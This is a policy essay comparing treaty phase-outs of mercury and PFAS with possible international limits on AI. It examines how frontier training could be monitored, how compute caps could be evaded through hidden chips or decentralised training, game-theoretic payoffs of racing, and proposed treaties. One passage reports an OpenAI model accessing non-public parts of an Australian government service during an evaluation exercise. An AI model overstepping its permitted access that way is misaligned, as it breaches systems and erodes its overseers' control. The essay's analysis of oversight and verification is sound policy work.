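Mercury evaporates, crosses borders and builds up in fish, so governments agreed on the Minamata Convention in 2013. The convention sets different phase-out dates for different uses of mercury.

| Use of mercury | End date | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Most batteries, switches and thermometers | 2020 | Mercury-free versions |
| Most compact fluorescent lamps | 2025 | LEDs |
| Making chlorine | 2025 | Membrane cells |
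| Fluorescent tubes for general lighting | 2026 or 2027 | LEDs |
| Dental fillings (amalgam) | 2034 | Resins and cements |
| Small-scale gold mining | None | No method as cheap and simple |

In November 2025, members agreed on 2034 as the end date for amalgam fillings. About 50 countries had already stopped using amalgam, but the United States still allows it (Global Health NOW, *Movement to Phase-Out Mercury in Dental Fillings Notches a Win*, 2025). In *COP6 decision on dental amalgam secures an equity-focused, patient-centred approach* (2025), the dentists' association, FDI World Dental Federation, takes credit for delaying the date from 2030. Dentists may still use amalgam after 2034 when they consider it necessary (Council of the EU, *Sixth meeting of the Conference of the Parties (COP6)*, 2025).

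Gold mining releases more mercury into the air than any other activity. Miners mix mercury with crushed ore, where it binds to the gold, then burn the mercury off. The Minamata Convention requires governments only to reduce this use and, where feasible, eliminate it. Other methods exist, but they need equipment and training that many poor miners can't afford.

### Chemicals for making chips

To print a circuit, chipmakers coat silicon with a material that releases acid where light strikes it, which lets them dissolve part of the coating and leave a pattern. Some of these coatings contained PFOS, a fluorinated chemical that hardly breaks down in nature and accumulates in people. Members of the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on persistent pollutants, restricted PFOS in 2009 but let chipmakers keep using it. They withdrew that permission at a 2019 meeting, after the industry had largely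 moved to other chemicals. At the same meeting, they banned a related chemical, PFOA, with a temporary exemption for chipmaking.

In 2025 the parties to the Stockholm Convention did much the same with a third group, long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, listing them for elimination "with specific exemptions" (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 28 April*, 2025). Before the vote, the proposal included exemptions of five years for various semiconductor uses and longer ones for parts to repair older vehicles, according to APA Engineering's *Stockholm Convention Targets Harmful PFAS Chemicals for 2026 Phase-Out*. The European Union reasoned that users need time to find alternatives, according to EU Monitor.

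The list of exemptions can grow. A critic in Down To Earth's *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical* complains that governments added some that the convention's expert committee had never discussed. According to a South African government notice, members also reopened an earlier ban on the plastic additive UV-328 to let aircraft makers use it in sealants and adhesives. Governments never asked anyone to make fewer chips or aircraft.

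### Broader limits: greenhouse gases and plastics

Barrett contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which capped greenhouse gas emissions across the entire economies of richer countries. Most of those gases come from burning fuel, which nearly every sector does. The United States refused to join. Canada joined, but by 2006 its emissions were 28% above its target, and it faced no effective penalty. According to Barrett's *The Paris Agreement* (2016), the Montreal Protocol has reduced greenhouse gas emissions four to five times as much as Kyoto was meant to, as a side effect of removing CFCs. He recommends separate climate agreements for particular gases and industries.

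Talks on a plastics treaty have stalled over a similar question of how much the treaty should cover. Governments began the talks in 2022 and planned to finish within two years. The talks collapsed in August 2025 after oil producers objected, according to Premium Beauty News' *Plastic pollution* (2026). About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of plastic production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil-producing countries oppose any limit on production, as KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports.

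The chair, Julio Cordano, has circulated a paper with optional wording that would leave production, or just the level of production, outside the treaty. Environmental groups say this favours the industry. Cordano replies that everybody has to be able to accept the treaty. Negotiators meet again in Nairobi in March 2027.

Plastic is used in packaging, cars, hospitals and electronics, and no single material could replace it in all of them. Many governments already ban items that shops can easily replace, such as thin carrier bags. But the lack of a substitute doesn't fully explain the deadlock, because the 100 countries that want action on production use plastic too. The strongest opponents produce oil and gas, the raw materials for plastic, and would lose sales. If the Nairobi meeting agreed on a binding cap, that would show that states can limit a widely used material without a replacement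 for each use.

### The function and the product

In these cases, governments removed a product where another could do the same job at a tolerable cost. Otherwise, they granted an exemption or set no end date. The substitute did not always have to exist when they signed. The prospect of further cuts to CFCs helped produce substitutes, and governments committed to ending CFCs completely only as the alternatives became clearer.

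A general-purpose technology is harder to replace because it supplies the function itself across many sectors. A factory can find another way to clean circuit boards without CFC-113, but it has no substitute for electronics. Bekar and colleagues include the absence of close substitutes in their definition, so as long as a technology fits that definition, its users would have nothing to switch to in a phase-out. Substitutes can arrive later, as electric motors did for the factory steam engine, but factory owners made that switch without a treaty requiring it.

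## AI as a general-purpose technology: which parts could be monitored

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's 2005 list of general-purpose technologies doesn't include AI, so whether AI qualifies depends on the evidence. *AI and the Economy* concludes that it has all three marks of a general-purpose technology. The evidence is strong for AI's rapid improvement and wide use, but thinner for its effect on its users' own research. How far states could monitor AI is a separate question, and the answer differs between training the most advanced models and using them.

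### The three marks in 2025 and 2026

Early studies could only estimate what AI might do. According to Hickey, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues found in 2023 that applications built on large AI models could help with around half of the tasks in the economy. In *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure* (2022), Ding wrote that it was too early to rank AI with electricity. But he cited a study of job advertisements in which machine learning looked more general-purpose than nanotechnology, which is on the list of general-purpose technologies.

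Surveys now measure how widely US firms and workers use AI. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of US firms used AI in some business function around the end of 2025, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Use was highest in large firms and knowledge-intensive sectors. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Workers report more use than firms do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share of people using generative AI at work at about 41% in November 2025. The trend among firms is harder to measure because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 from use in producing goods or services to use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

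Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates cited in Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). At the lowest of these rates, the requirement would fall more than 400-fold in five and a half years. Computer memory took about twenty years to become cheaper by that factor. The record for computing capacity at a single site has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to *AI data centers*, a collection of studies by the research institute Epoch AI.

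The best evidence on users' own research comes from software. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that generative AI led programmers to try unfamiliar libraries (ready-made blocks of code) and to combine libraries in new ways. Software may be a favourable case, since a programmer can test an idea within minutes. Hickey also mentions AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures and helps researchers look for drugs.

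The effect on economy-wide productivity is less clear. *Who is using AI to code?* is optimistic but notes that the early effects of general-purpose technologies have been hard to identify. Spending is easier to measure. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking had doubled to 1.4% of US GDP by early 2026, according to Epoch AI.

A real gain in productivity could be too small to show up in economy-wide figures. If AI raised output per worker by 5% over three years in firms that employ 32% of workers, the whole economy would gain 1.6%, or about half a percentage point a year, which ordinary swings in productivity could easily hide. Firms may also need time to reorganise, as factory owners did with electric motors, and until they have, nobody can tell a delayed effect from no effect. Weak figures would count more against large growth forecasts than against calling AI general-purpose,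 since Bekar and colleagues don't include productivity in their definition of the term.

### What an inspector could see at each stage

Hickey, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote *The GPT Dilemma*, rates how easily an outsider could tell civilian from military AI at four stages of a model's life cycle. His ratings are in the middle column of the table. The last column applies Vaynman and Volpe's idea of integration, which concerns what else an inspection would reveal.

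| Stage | How easily an outsider can tell civilian from military | What else an inspector might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data: low. Algorithms: very low. Computing power: low to medium | The developer's trade secrets, and other customers' work on the same chips |
| Model capabilities | Falls as models become more general | Weaknesses in every system built on the model |
| Uses | Weapons hardware: high. Software: medium | Customers' private data and military plans |
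| Deployment | Higher if military and civilian versions differ | Which armed units depend on AI, and for what |

Developers first train a model on vast amounts of general material, from which an inspector would learn little about the model's purpose. They can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set. An inspector who found satellite pictures of missile launchers in that set would learn much more. Algorithms are less useful to inspectors, because their broad principles are common knowledge and developers guard the details. Computing power leaves physical traces such as heat and electricity use, but the chips that run a climate model can also run a war simulation. Hickey expected chips inside weapons to be older and tougher than those in data centres, but noted that intelligence analysis and weapons research can use ordinary chips.

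At the second stage, an inspector could test what the model can do. The test wouldn't show what the owner intends to use the model for, since a skill such as long-term planning is useful to both a company and a military. The result may also soon be out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training, so a government could change a model with little further computation after the inspectors left.

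Uses of AI are easiest to identify when they involve special equipment. A missile battery is recognisable whatever software runs it, which is why Hickey prefers limits on weapons platforms to limits on models. When a use involves only software, an inspector could read the developer's records of what customers ask a model to do. But the developer has no such records when an army runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

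At the deployment stage, inspectors could look at contracts, testing procedures and rules for military customers. Even on a military base, though, they would struggle to confirm which model a weapon uses, because technicians can easily change the software. Hickey suggests a conversion rate, meaning the percentage improvement in military capabilities that results from a 1 per cent improvement in civilian ones. A rate close to 1 means that civilian progress is also military progress. He thought the rate was low in 2024, because models were too unreliable for many military jobs, and expected it to rise as they improved.

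Logistics is one of Hickey's examples of a task with both civilian and military uses. A supermarket chain could give a model the stock in 60 warehouses, the orders from 900 shops and a list of closed roads, and have it plan the next day's deliveries. An army could give the same model the fuel and shells in 60 depots, the requests from 900 units and a list of destroyed bridges. The chips, training data and weights would be identical, and so would the model's score on a route-planning test. Only the information that users enter would differ. To see that information, an inspector would have to read the supermarket's commercial records or the army's supply plans, which would show where the army was preparing to fight.

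### Why frontier training is easier to find

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is far more concentrated than using one. Barnett estimates that training may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while a handful can run the finished model. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to such training, but the contrast between training and use is not in dispute.

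The supply chain for these chips narrows at a few points. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* shows that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has most of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* estimates that the four leading designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, and much of the rest went into phones and personal computers. Inspectors would learn more from the factories that make high-bandwidth memory, which has three major suppliers, and from the advanced packaging plants that join memory to processors, because almost all of their output goes into AI chips.

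The largest data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks 99 of them, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, then estimate power from the cooling. At a Google site in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of about 210 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

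Epoch AI estimates that its public database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Smaller sites and some buildings without visible fans are easy to miss. Intelligence agencies could presumably do better, but images from above don't show which chips are inside, or how many, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The type of chip matters because some chips deliver much more computing per megawatt than others. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and draws 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). On Epoch AI's figures, the Colossus 2 data centre gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt.

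### Checking a limit on large training runs

A limit on training would cap the total number of arithmetic operations in a run:

operations = chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁵ operations as a common figure in proposals. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and it is reasonable to assume that training achieves 30% of that. At that rate, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about two days and 1,000 in about 193 days.

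Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors could check such a limit. They would first find the chips by visiting data centres and monitoring new production, and use cameras to make sure none were removed. Each data centre would keep a register of what its chips did. Inspectors would repeat a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted, and check that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run.

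If a site has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 95% of the chips' time over 30 days, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 4.6 million chip-hours, so the site could not have completed one alone in that unexplained time, though thirteen such sites working together could have.

This kind of limit avoids the hardest problem in the supermarket example, because inspectors would not have to decide whether a run was civilian or military. Similarly, the 1946 plan for atomic energy would have made any unauthorised uranium mine a violation, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would still have to tell training apart from ordinary use of a finished model. Training needs much faster connections between chips, so Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips in sets of, say, 128 with only slow links to the outside. Each set could answer users' questions but would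 be poorly suited to contributing to a large training run.

Inspections could still expose secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for methods that confirm what chips are doing without revealing models or data. They propose six largely independent checks:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that monitor data passing between chips
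- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three could start fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Much of the technology for the others does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it. Scher and Thiergart also expect most of their methods to need years of development.

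Hidden chips are a more basic problem. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. A secret stock of 100,000 would be only 0.5 per cent of these, so a small counting error could conceal enough chips for a frontier training run. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at large plutonium plants.

### What weakens the limit

Better algorithms would make any fixed training limit outdated. At the lowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years for the same length of time. At the highest rate, one chip would be enough. These estimates are too far apart to say how long a limit would last. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the limit whenever developers reach the same test results with less computing. CoCom had to keep raising its limits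 because ordinary computers were catching up with them, but a training limit would have to keep falling, and each cut would bring more and smaller computing centres under inspection. Barnett concludes that governments would also have to restrict some AI research for the limit to last more than a few months.

Developers can also spread a training run over many places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link several of their own data centres, which would still be visible, from groups that pool computers over the internet. With ordinary home connections and the simplest method, training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take about 5,000 years, because the computers have to exchange updates after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes a technique that lets each computer take up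 to 500 steps between exchanges with little loss of quality.

The largest training runs conducted over the internet have used about a thousandth of the computing power of frontier runs. Their computing power was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because their organisers can't gather enough chips. That limit on volunteers may not apply to a government that breaks a treaty, which could buy its own chips and put them in several hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres.

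A limit on training does not restrict models that already exist. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers routinely make many copies during training, and nobody has found a way to prove to another government that every copy has been deleted. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, or use its answers to train a smaller one, with far less computing power than the original developer needed.

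Computing power used after training is another gap in monitoring. A model that works on a problem for longer, or tries many answers and picks the best, can do more than its training alone would suggest. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that inspectors couldn't close this gap by looking for unusually heavy use, since better algorithms will reduce the computing power this needs, too. Barnett thinks that dangerous levels of use might still require large data centres, which inspectors would already be watching.

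The line between training and use is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and its developers train it on the scored results, so running the model makes up much of the work of training. For INTELLECT-2, a 2025 model, the computers generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the weights, according to Epoch AI. Slow connections between groups of chips would do little to stop developers from generating these attempts.

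### Uses and frontier development

Limits on how people use AI would face all the obstacles that earlier proposals met. Firms across the economy would lose something they already rely on. Inspectors would have to read private records to find a forbidden use, and armed forces would have good reason to keep inspectors out. States could still ban particular weapons that contain AI, because they can see the weapons.

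Limits on frontier training would face fewer obstacles. Inspectors could concentrate on chips and large sites, and the immediate civilian loss would be small because people could keep using existing models. The loss might be larger later, because a cap would also discourage research in the sectors that would have built on better models.

Once someone has released the weights of a dangerous model, a limit on training can't contain it, and governments would have to control its use instead.

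## Whether the risk of catastrophe would change what states accept

A limit on frontier training would be easier to monitor than a limit on use, but governments would also need a reason to want one, and fear of catastrophe might provide it. Many AI researchers worry that superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every intellectual task, could escape human control and kill everyone, including the people who built it. No earlier general-purpose technology carried that risk. Some writers expect states to develop such AI anyway. Others consider the record of earlier technologies a poor guide to one this dangerous, and a few have drafted treaties that would stop the most advanced development.

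### How a shared risk changes the payoffs

For the two states in the earlier payoff tables, free use now means racing to build more powerful AI. Each state gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose that a race also brings a probability p of a catastrophe that reduces each state's payoff by 100, whether one state races or both do. The table shows one state's expected payoffs.

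| | The other state restrains itself | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain itself** | 3 | −100p |
| **Race** | 4 − 100p | 1 − 100p |

If the other state restrains itself, a state does better by racing only if p is below 1%. If the other state races, the first state faces an expected loss of 100p whatever it does, and it gets 1 more by racing. Above 1%, each state therefore wants to do what the other does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both states prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because each state will hold back only if it trusts the other to do so.

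A state that expects its rival to restrain itself with probability q does better by restraining itself too when q is above 1/(100p), so the trust required falls as p rises.

| Risk of catastrophe (p) | Payoff from racing alone | Confidence in the rival needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.9 | Racing always pays more |
| 1% | 3 | 100% |
| 2% | 2 | 50% |
| 5% | −1 | 20% |
| 10% | −6 | 10% |

Inspectors have an easier task here than in a prisoner's dilemma, because the governments they have to reassure would rather comply and so have a reason to help them. But misplaced trust does little harm in the example, since a state that holds back while its rival races ends up only 1 point worse off than if it had raced too. If the rival's victory meant subjugation, holding back alone might score −20 before counting the catastrophe. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, the state would then have to be 84% sure that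 its rival would hold back, instead of 20%, before doing so itself.

The risk also makes states willing to give up more civilian benefit (b in the earlier tables). Without the risk, neither state wanted an agreement once b exceeded 2. With it, both want one as long as b is below 2 + 100p, where p is the risk, so the limit is 7 at a risk of 5%. A higher risk is needed to stop states from cheating than to make them want an agreement. If b is 2.5, both want an agreement once p passes 0.5%, but each would still gain by cheating until p passes 3.5%.

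Two racers may create more danger than one, for instance because each skips safety tests to stay ahead. If each racer independently creates a 5% risk, two create a 9.75% risk. A state whose rival is racing then expects −5 from restraint and −8.75 from racing too, so it holds back. If the first and second racers each add more than one percentage point of risk, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the states don't need a treaty. If only the second racer adds that much, each state wants to race only when the other doesn't, and may try to frighten the other into giving up.

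Governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one believes p is 5% and the other believes it is 0.1%, whether one state races or both do. The sceptical government expects racing to yield 0.9 more than restraint if its rival holds back, and 1 more if its rival races, so it races. The worried government foresees this and races too, because it values a mutual race at −4 and restraining alone at −5. The sceptic would still prefer mutual restraint, worth 3, to a mutual race, which it values at 0.9. It might therefore sign a treaty, but it would gain by cheating. If someone could verify compliance, the worried government could pay the sceptic slightly more than 0.9 to comply and still do far better than in a mutual race.

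The worried government is in a weaker position if it also thinks a second racer would nearly double the risk. It will then hold back whatever the sceptic does, so the sceptic can expect 3.9 from racing alone and only 3 from a treaty. Fear makes the worried government want an agreement more, but it can no longer credibly threaten to race, and that threat was the sceptic's reason to sign.

The figure of 100 is arbitrary. If the loss from catastrophe were 1,000, the 1% threshold would fall to 0.1%. The result depends on how the expected loss compares with the advantage of racing alone.

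### The case that the pattern will hold

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed which technologies people develop and in what order. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Peter Barnett who writes about monitoring chips.)

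Their first evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and professional armies.

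Barnett and colleagues argue that control of a technology depends on whether it has substitutes. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built or kept them despite efforts to stop their spread. Barnett and colleagues do not consider human cloning a counterexample, because it would take decades or centuries to give a country a real advantage. AI could raise productivity in almost every activity much sooner, so they expect any country that refuses it to fall far behind.

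Simultaneous inventions occurred when nobody was trying to stop the inventors, so they are weak evidence about treaties. The failed restrictions that Barnett and colleagues cite are censorship of the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and the American encryption controls. In each case a government tried to control its own subjects or keep a technology from others, and none involved rival powers agreeing to hold back together. Barnett and colleagues also concede that governments may be able to delay a technology, and most advocates of an AI treaty want a delay of some decades.

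Two critics dispute the essay's determinism. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, accepts that humanity is poorly coordinated now but thinks it could get better at acting as a whole. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that people can still influence which technologies come first. Both points are reasonable, though neither shows that rival governments will coordinate in time. A more basic problem is that the essay assumes the technology benefits whoever adopts it. The incentive that supposedly makes the race inevitable disappears if racing carries a large enough risk of destroying the winner.

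Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject determinism but also oppose restricting who can develop AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and expect its effects to spread over decades, because firms and institutions change slowly. They think limiting advanced AI to a few developers would be unenforceable, since many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. They also consider such limits brittle, because a single leak would defeat a policy that relies on keeping a model secret.

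They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm. Against AI-written scam emails, for example, they would improve email filters and staff training instead of trying to build a model that can't write a persuasive email. Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), warns that governments that neglect resilience may have to resort to restrictions that cost more and work less well.

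Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its developers' intentions, a speculative risk. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements ruled out an impact. They suggest that the true risk from misalignment may also be zero, and that research may be able to show this. Until then, they argue, nobody has a sound basis for estimating its probability, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

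This is a good objection to treating any particular value of p as a measurement. But governments have to decide before the research is finished, and refusing to estimate p doesn't make it zero. The objection is most useful for predicting what states will do. Without evidence that settles the question, one government can reasonably put p at 5% and another at 0.1%, and the example above shows how bad the result of that disagreement can be.

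Their account of where the danger arises looks weaker than it did in 2025. They expect most risk to come from deploying AI, after a system has proved reliable on less important tasks. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached records about individual patients, so the harm was small, but the intrusion happened before anyone had deployed the model.

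Even people who think AI is exceptional may oppose restraint. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with earlier technologies, but still concludes that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

### Technologies that states gave up

Legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks people underestimate how often states hold back from developing a technology. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists technologies that governments delayed or abandoned although many people at the time thought them inevitable. Edward Teller's planned bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned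 most of them.

The reasons varied. Some governments feared the risks or wanted to honour a treaty, while others ran out of money or fell into bureaucratic quarrels. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

Maas argues that cases of restraint are easy to miss because abandoned plans leave little or no public record, while the weapons that states built are well known. Later observers also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, so they don't count abandoning it as restraint.

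The research group AI Impacts has collected similar cases, including vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Governments made little use of these trials even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when faster results could have saved many lives. The trials are a better counterexample to the determinists' view than human cloning, because their benefit would have come quickly.

The list is less encouraging for a treaty between rivals. In most of these cases, the state that held back already had another way to meet the same need. Teller's bomb would have added little to an arsenal that could already destroy any city, and researchers could test vaccines by ordinary trials. The case closest to a general-purpose technology is OGAS, a Soviet plan for a national computer network. The Soviet leadership's decision to drop it did not stop the United States from developing the networks that became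 the internet.

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear example of a major power agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology for which it had no substitute. Nuclear weapons were a superior substitute for biological ones. The Outer Space Treaty banned deployments that were not thought useful at the time, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once missile defence began to look workable. Smaller states have accepted tighter limits, but many of them relied on a major power for protection.

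Maas is cautious about applying the historical record to AI. States found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to develop with nothing to sell along the way, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. By contrast, many companies compete to develop AI, and they earn money from each new model.

No earlier case tests the new payoffs directly. People in the 1930s feared bombers, but a country that built them expected its enemy to suffer, not itself. A state with nuclear weapons can decide not to use them, whereas the proposed danger from superintelligence comes from building it at all and falls on the builder too. CFCs are a closer case because every country's production damaged the ozone layer they all shared. Governments did agree to stop producing CFCs, but they had good measurements of the damage and substitutes within reach.

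### Treaties for the frontier

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early proposal to limit frontier training, combined principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention in a ban on training above a set amount of computing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the fullest version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at all tasks.

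| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| New training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Linked chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Banned |
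| Use of existing models, and safe specialised AI such as self-driving cars | Allowed |

The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. A technical body would propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change them immediately, but the changes would expire after 30 days unless the council approved them. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed outside. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then disrupt the project by other means. The halt would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which might take decades.

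The H100 limit fits the limits on training. At the speed and efficiency assumed in the earlier calculation, 16 H100s would take about 12 days to reach the approval threshold of 10²² operations and more than three years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore easily break the approval rule, but a banned run would be very slow.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better algorithms would keep lowering the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run. Without such restrictions, they warn, even home computers could eventually become dangerous.

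These terms would cover much more than frontier AI. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times as much training compute as the proposed limit allows. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so many universities and medium-sized companies would have to move their chips into monitored buildings. Governments would also have to keep track of thousands or tens of thousands of researchers. In the classification used for the historical record, this would count as a restriction on the technology itself that binds the leading powers.

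Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt financial markets and risk exposing secrets. They also accept that governments could misuse the monitoring. They argue that racing is worse on the same counts, since whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence could have more power than any government has ever had.

They give two reasons not to wait for clearer warnings, even though waiting would be less burdensome. Nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, and once one exists, governments would have to police its use as well as training. They also oppose having the United States stop alone, which they estimate would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a pact between the United States and China would last perhaps two years unless the two countries enforced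 it on everyone else.

They concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They therefore suggest starting with transparency measures and adding limits as concern grows. In the payoff model this is a sensible way to build trust, but it will not persuade a government that believes p is 0.1%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the broader choices.

| Option | Who may develop advanced AI | What the others receive | Precedent |
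|---|---|---|---|
| "NPT+": non-proliferation with agreed norms of use | A few leading states | Economic help, and perhaps access to AI through online services | The Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Verifiable limits | States and companies, up to a cap | The same cap | None that bound the major powers on a comparable technology |
| International monopoly | One international body | A share of the benefits | The Acheson-Lilienthal plan, never adopted |

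They add that a single country might simply end up dominating AI without any agreement, which they consider quite possible.

NPT+ is the easiest to negotiate because the leading powers give up little. But it leaves them racing each other, the dangerous outcome in the example above. NPT+ would be enough only if the danger levelled off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, extra warheads added little, and they could agree to cut their numbers. Nobody knows whether advances in AI will also reach a point where they add little.

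A cap would deal with the risk from development, but only if states could discover cheating early enough to stop it. Governments would also consider what position they would be in if the agreement collapsed. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a cap could keep several competitors level, so that a collapse would leave more of them on the verge of a breakthrough. They think a cap would be easiest to agree on before any country pulls far ahead.

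An international monopoly would need less intrusive inspection, because it would hold the chips needed for advanced AI and inspectors would not have to judge the purpose of each country's training runs. But whoever captured it would gain enormous power. One possible safeguard is to require digital keys from both the United States and China before a training run can start. Another is to put the computers where any major power could destroy them. The paper concludes that it is too early to say which arrangement is most feasible.

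### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No government has accepted a limit of this kind. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue for governments. Both cover only non-military AI. The panel summarises research without prescribing policy, and neither body can make binding rules.

The United States and China have gone a little further with each other. They agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). At the time, they were considering a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, though mutual distrust and accusations of AI theft complicated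 the talks (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", while China's foreign ministry calls them a dialogue on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected to discuss checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's summary mentioned neither. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the next round was due that month, though no separate date had been announced. It also reported that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or which incidents they would report.

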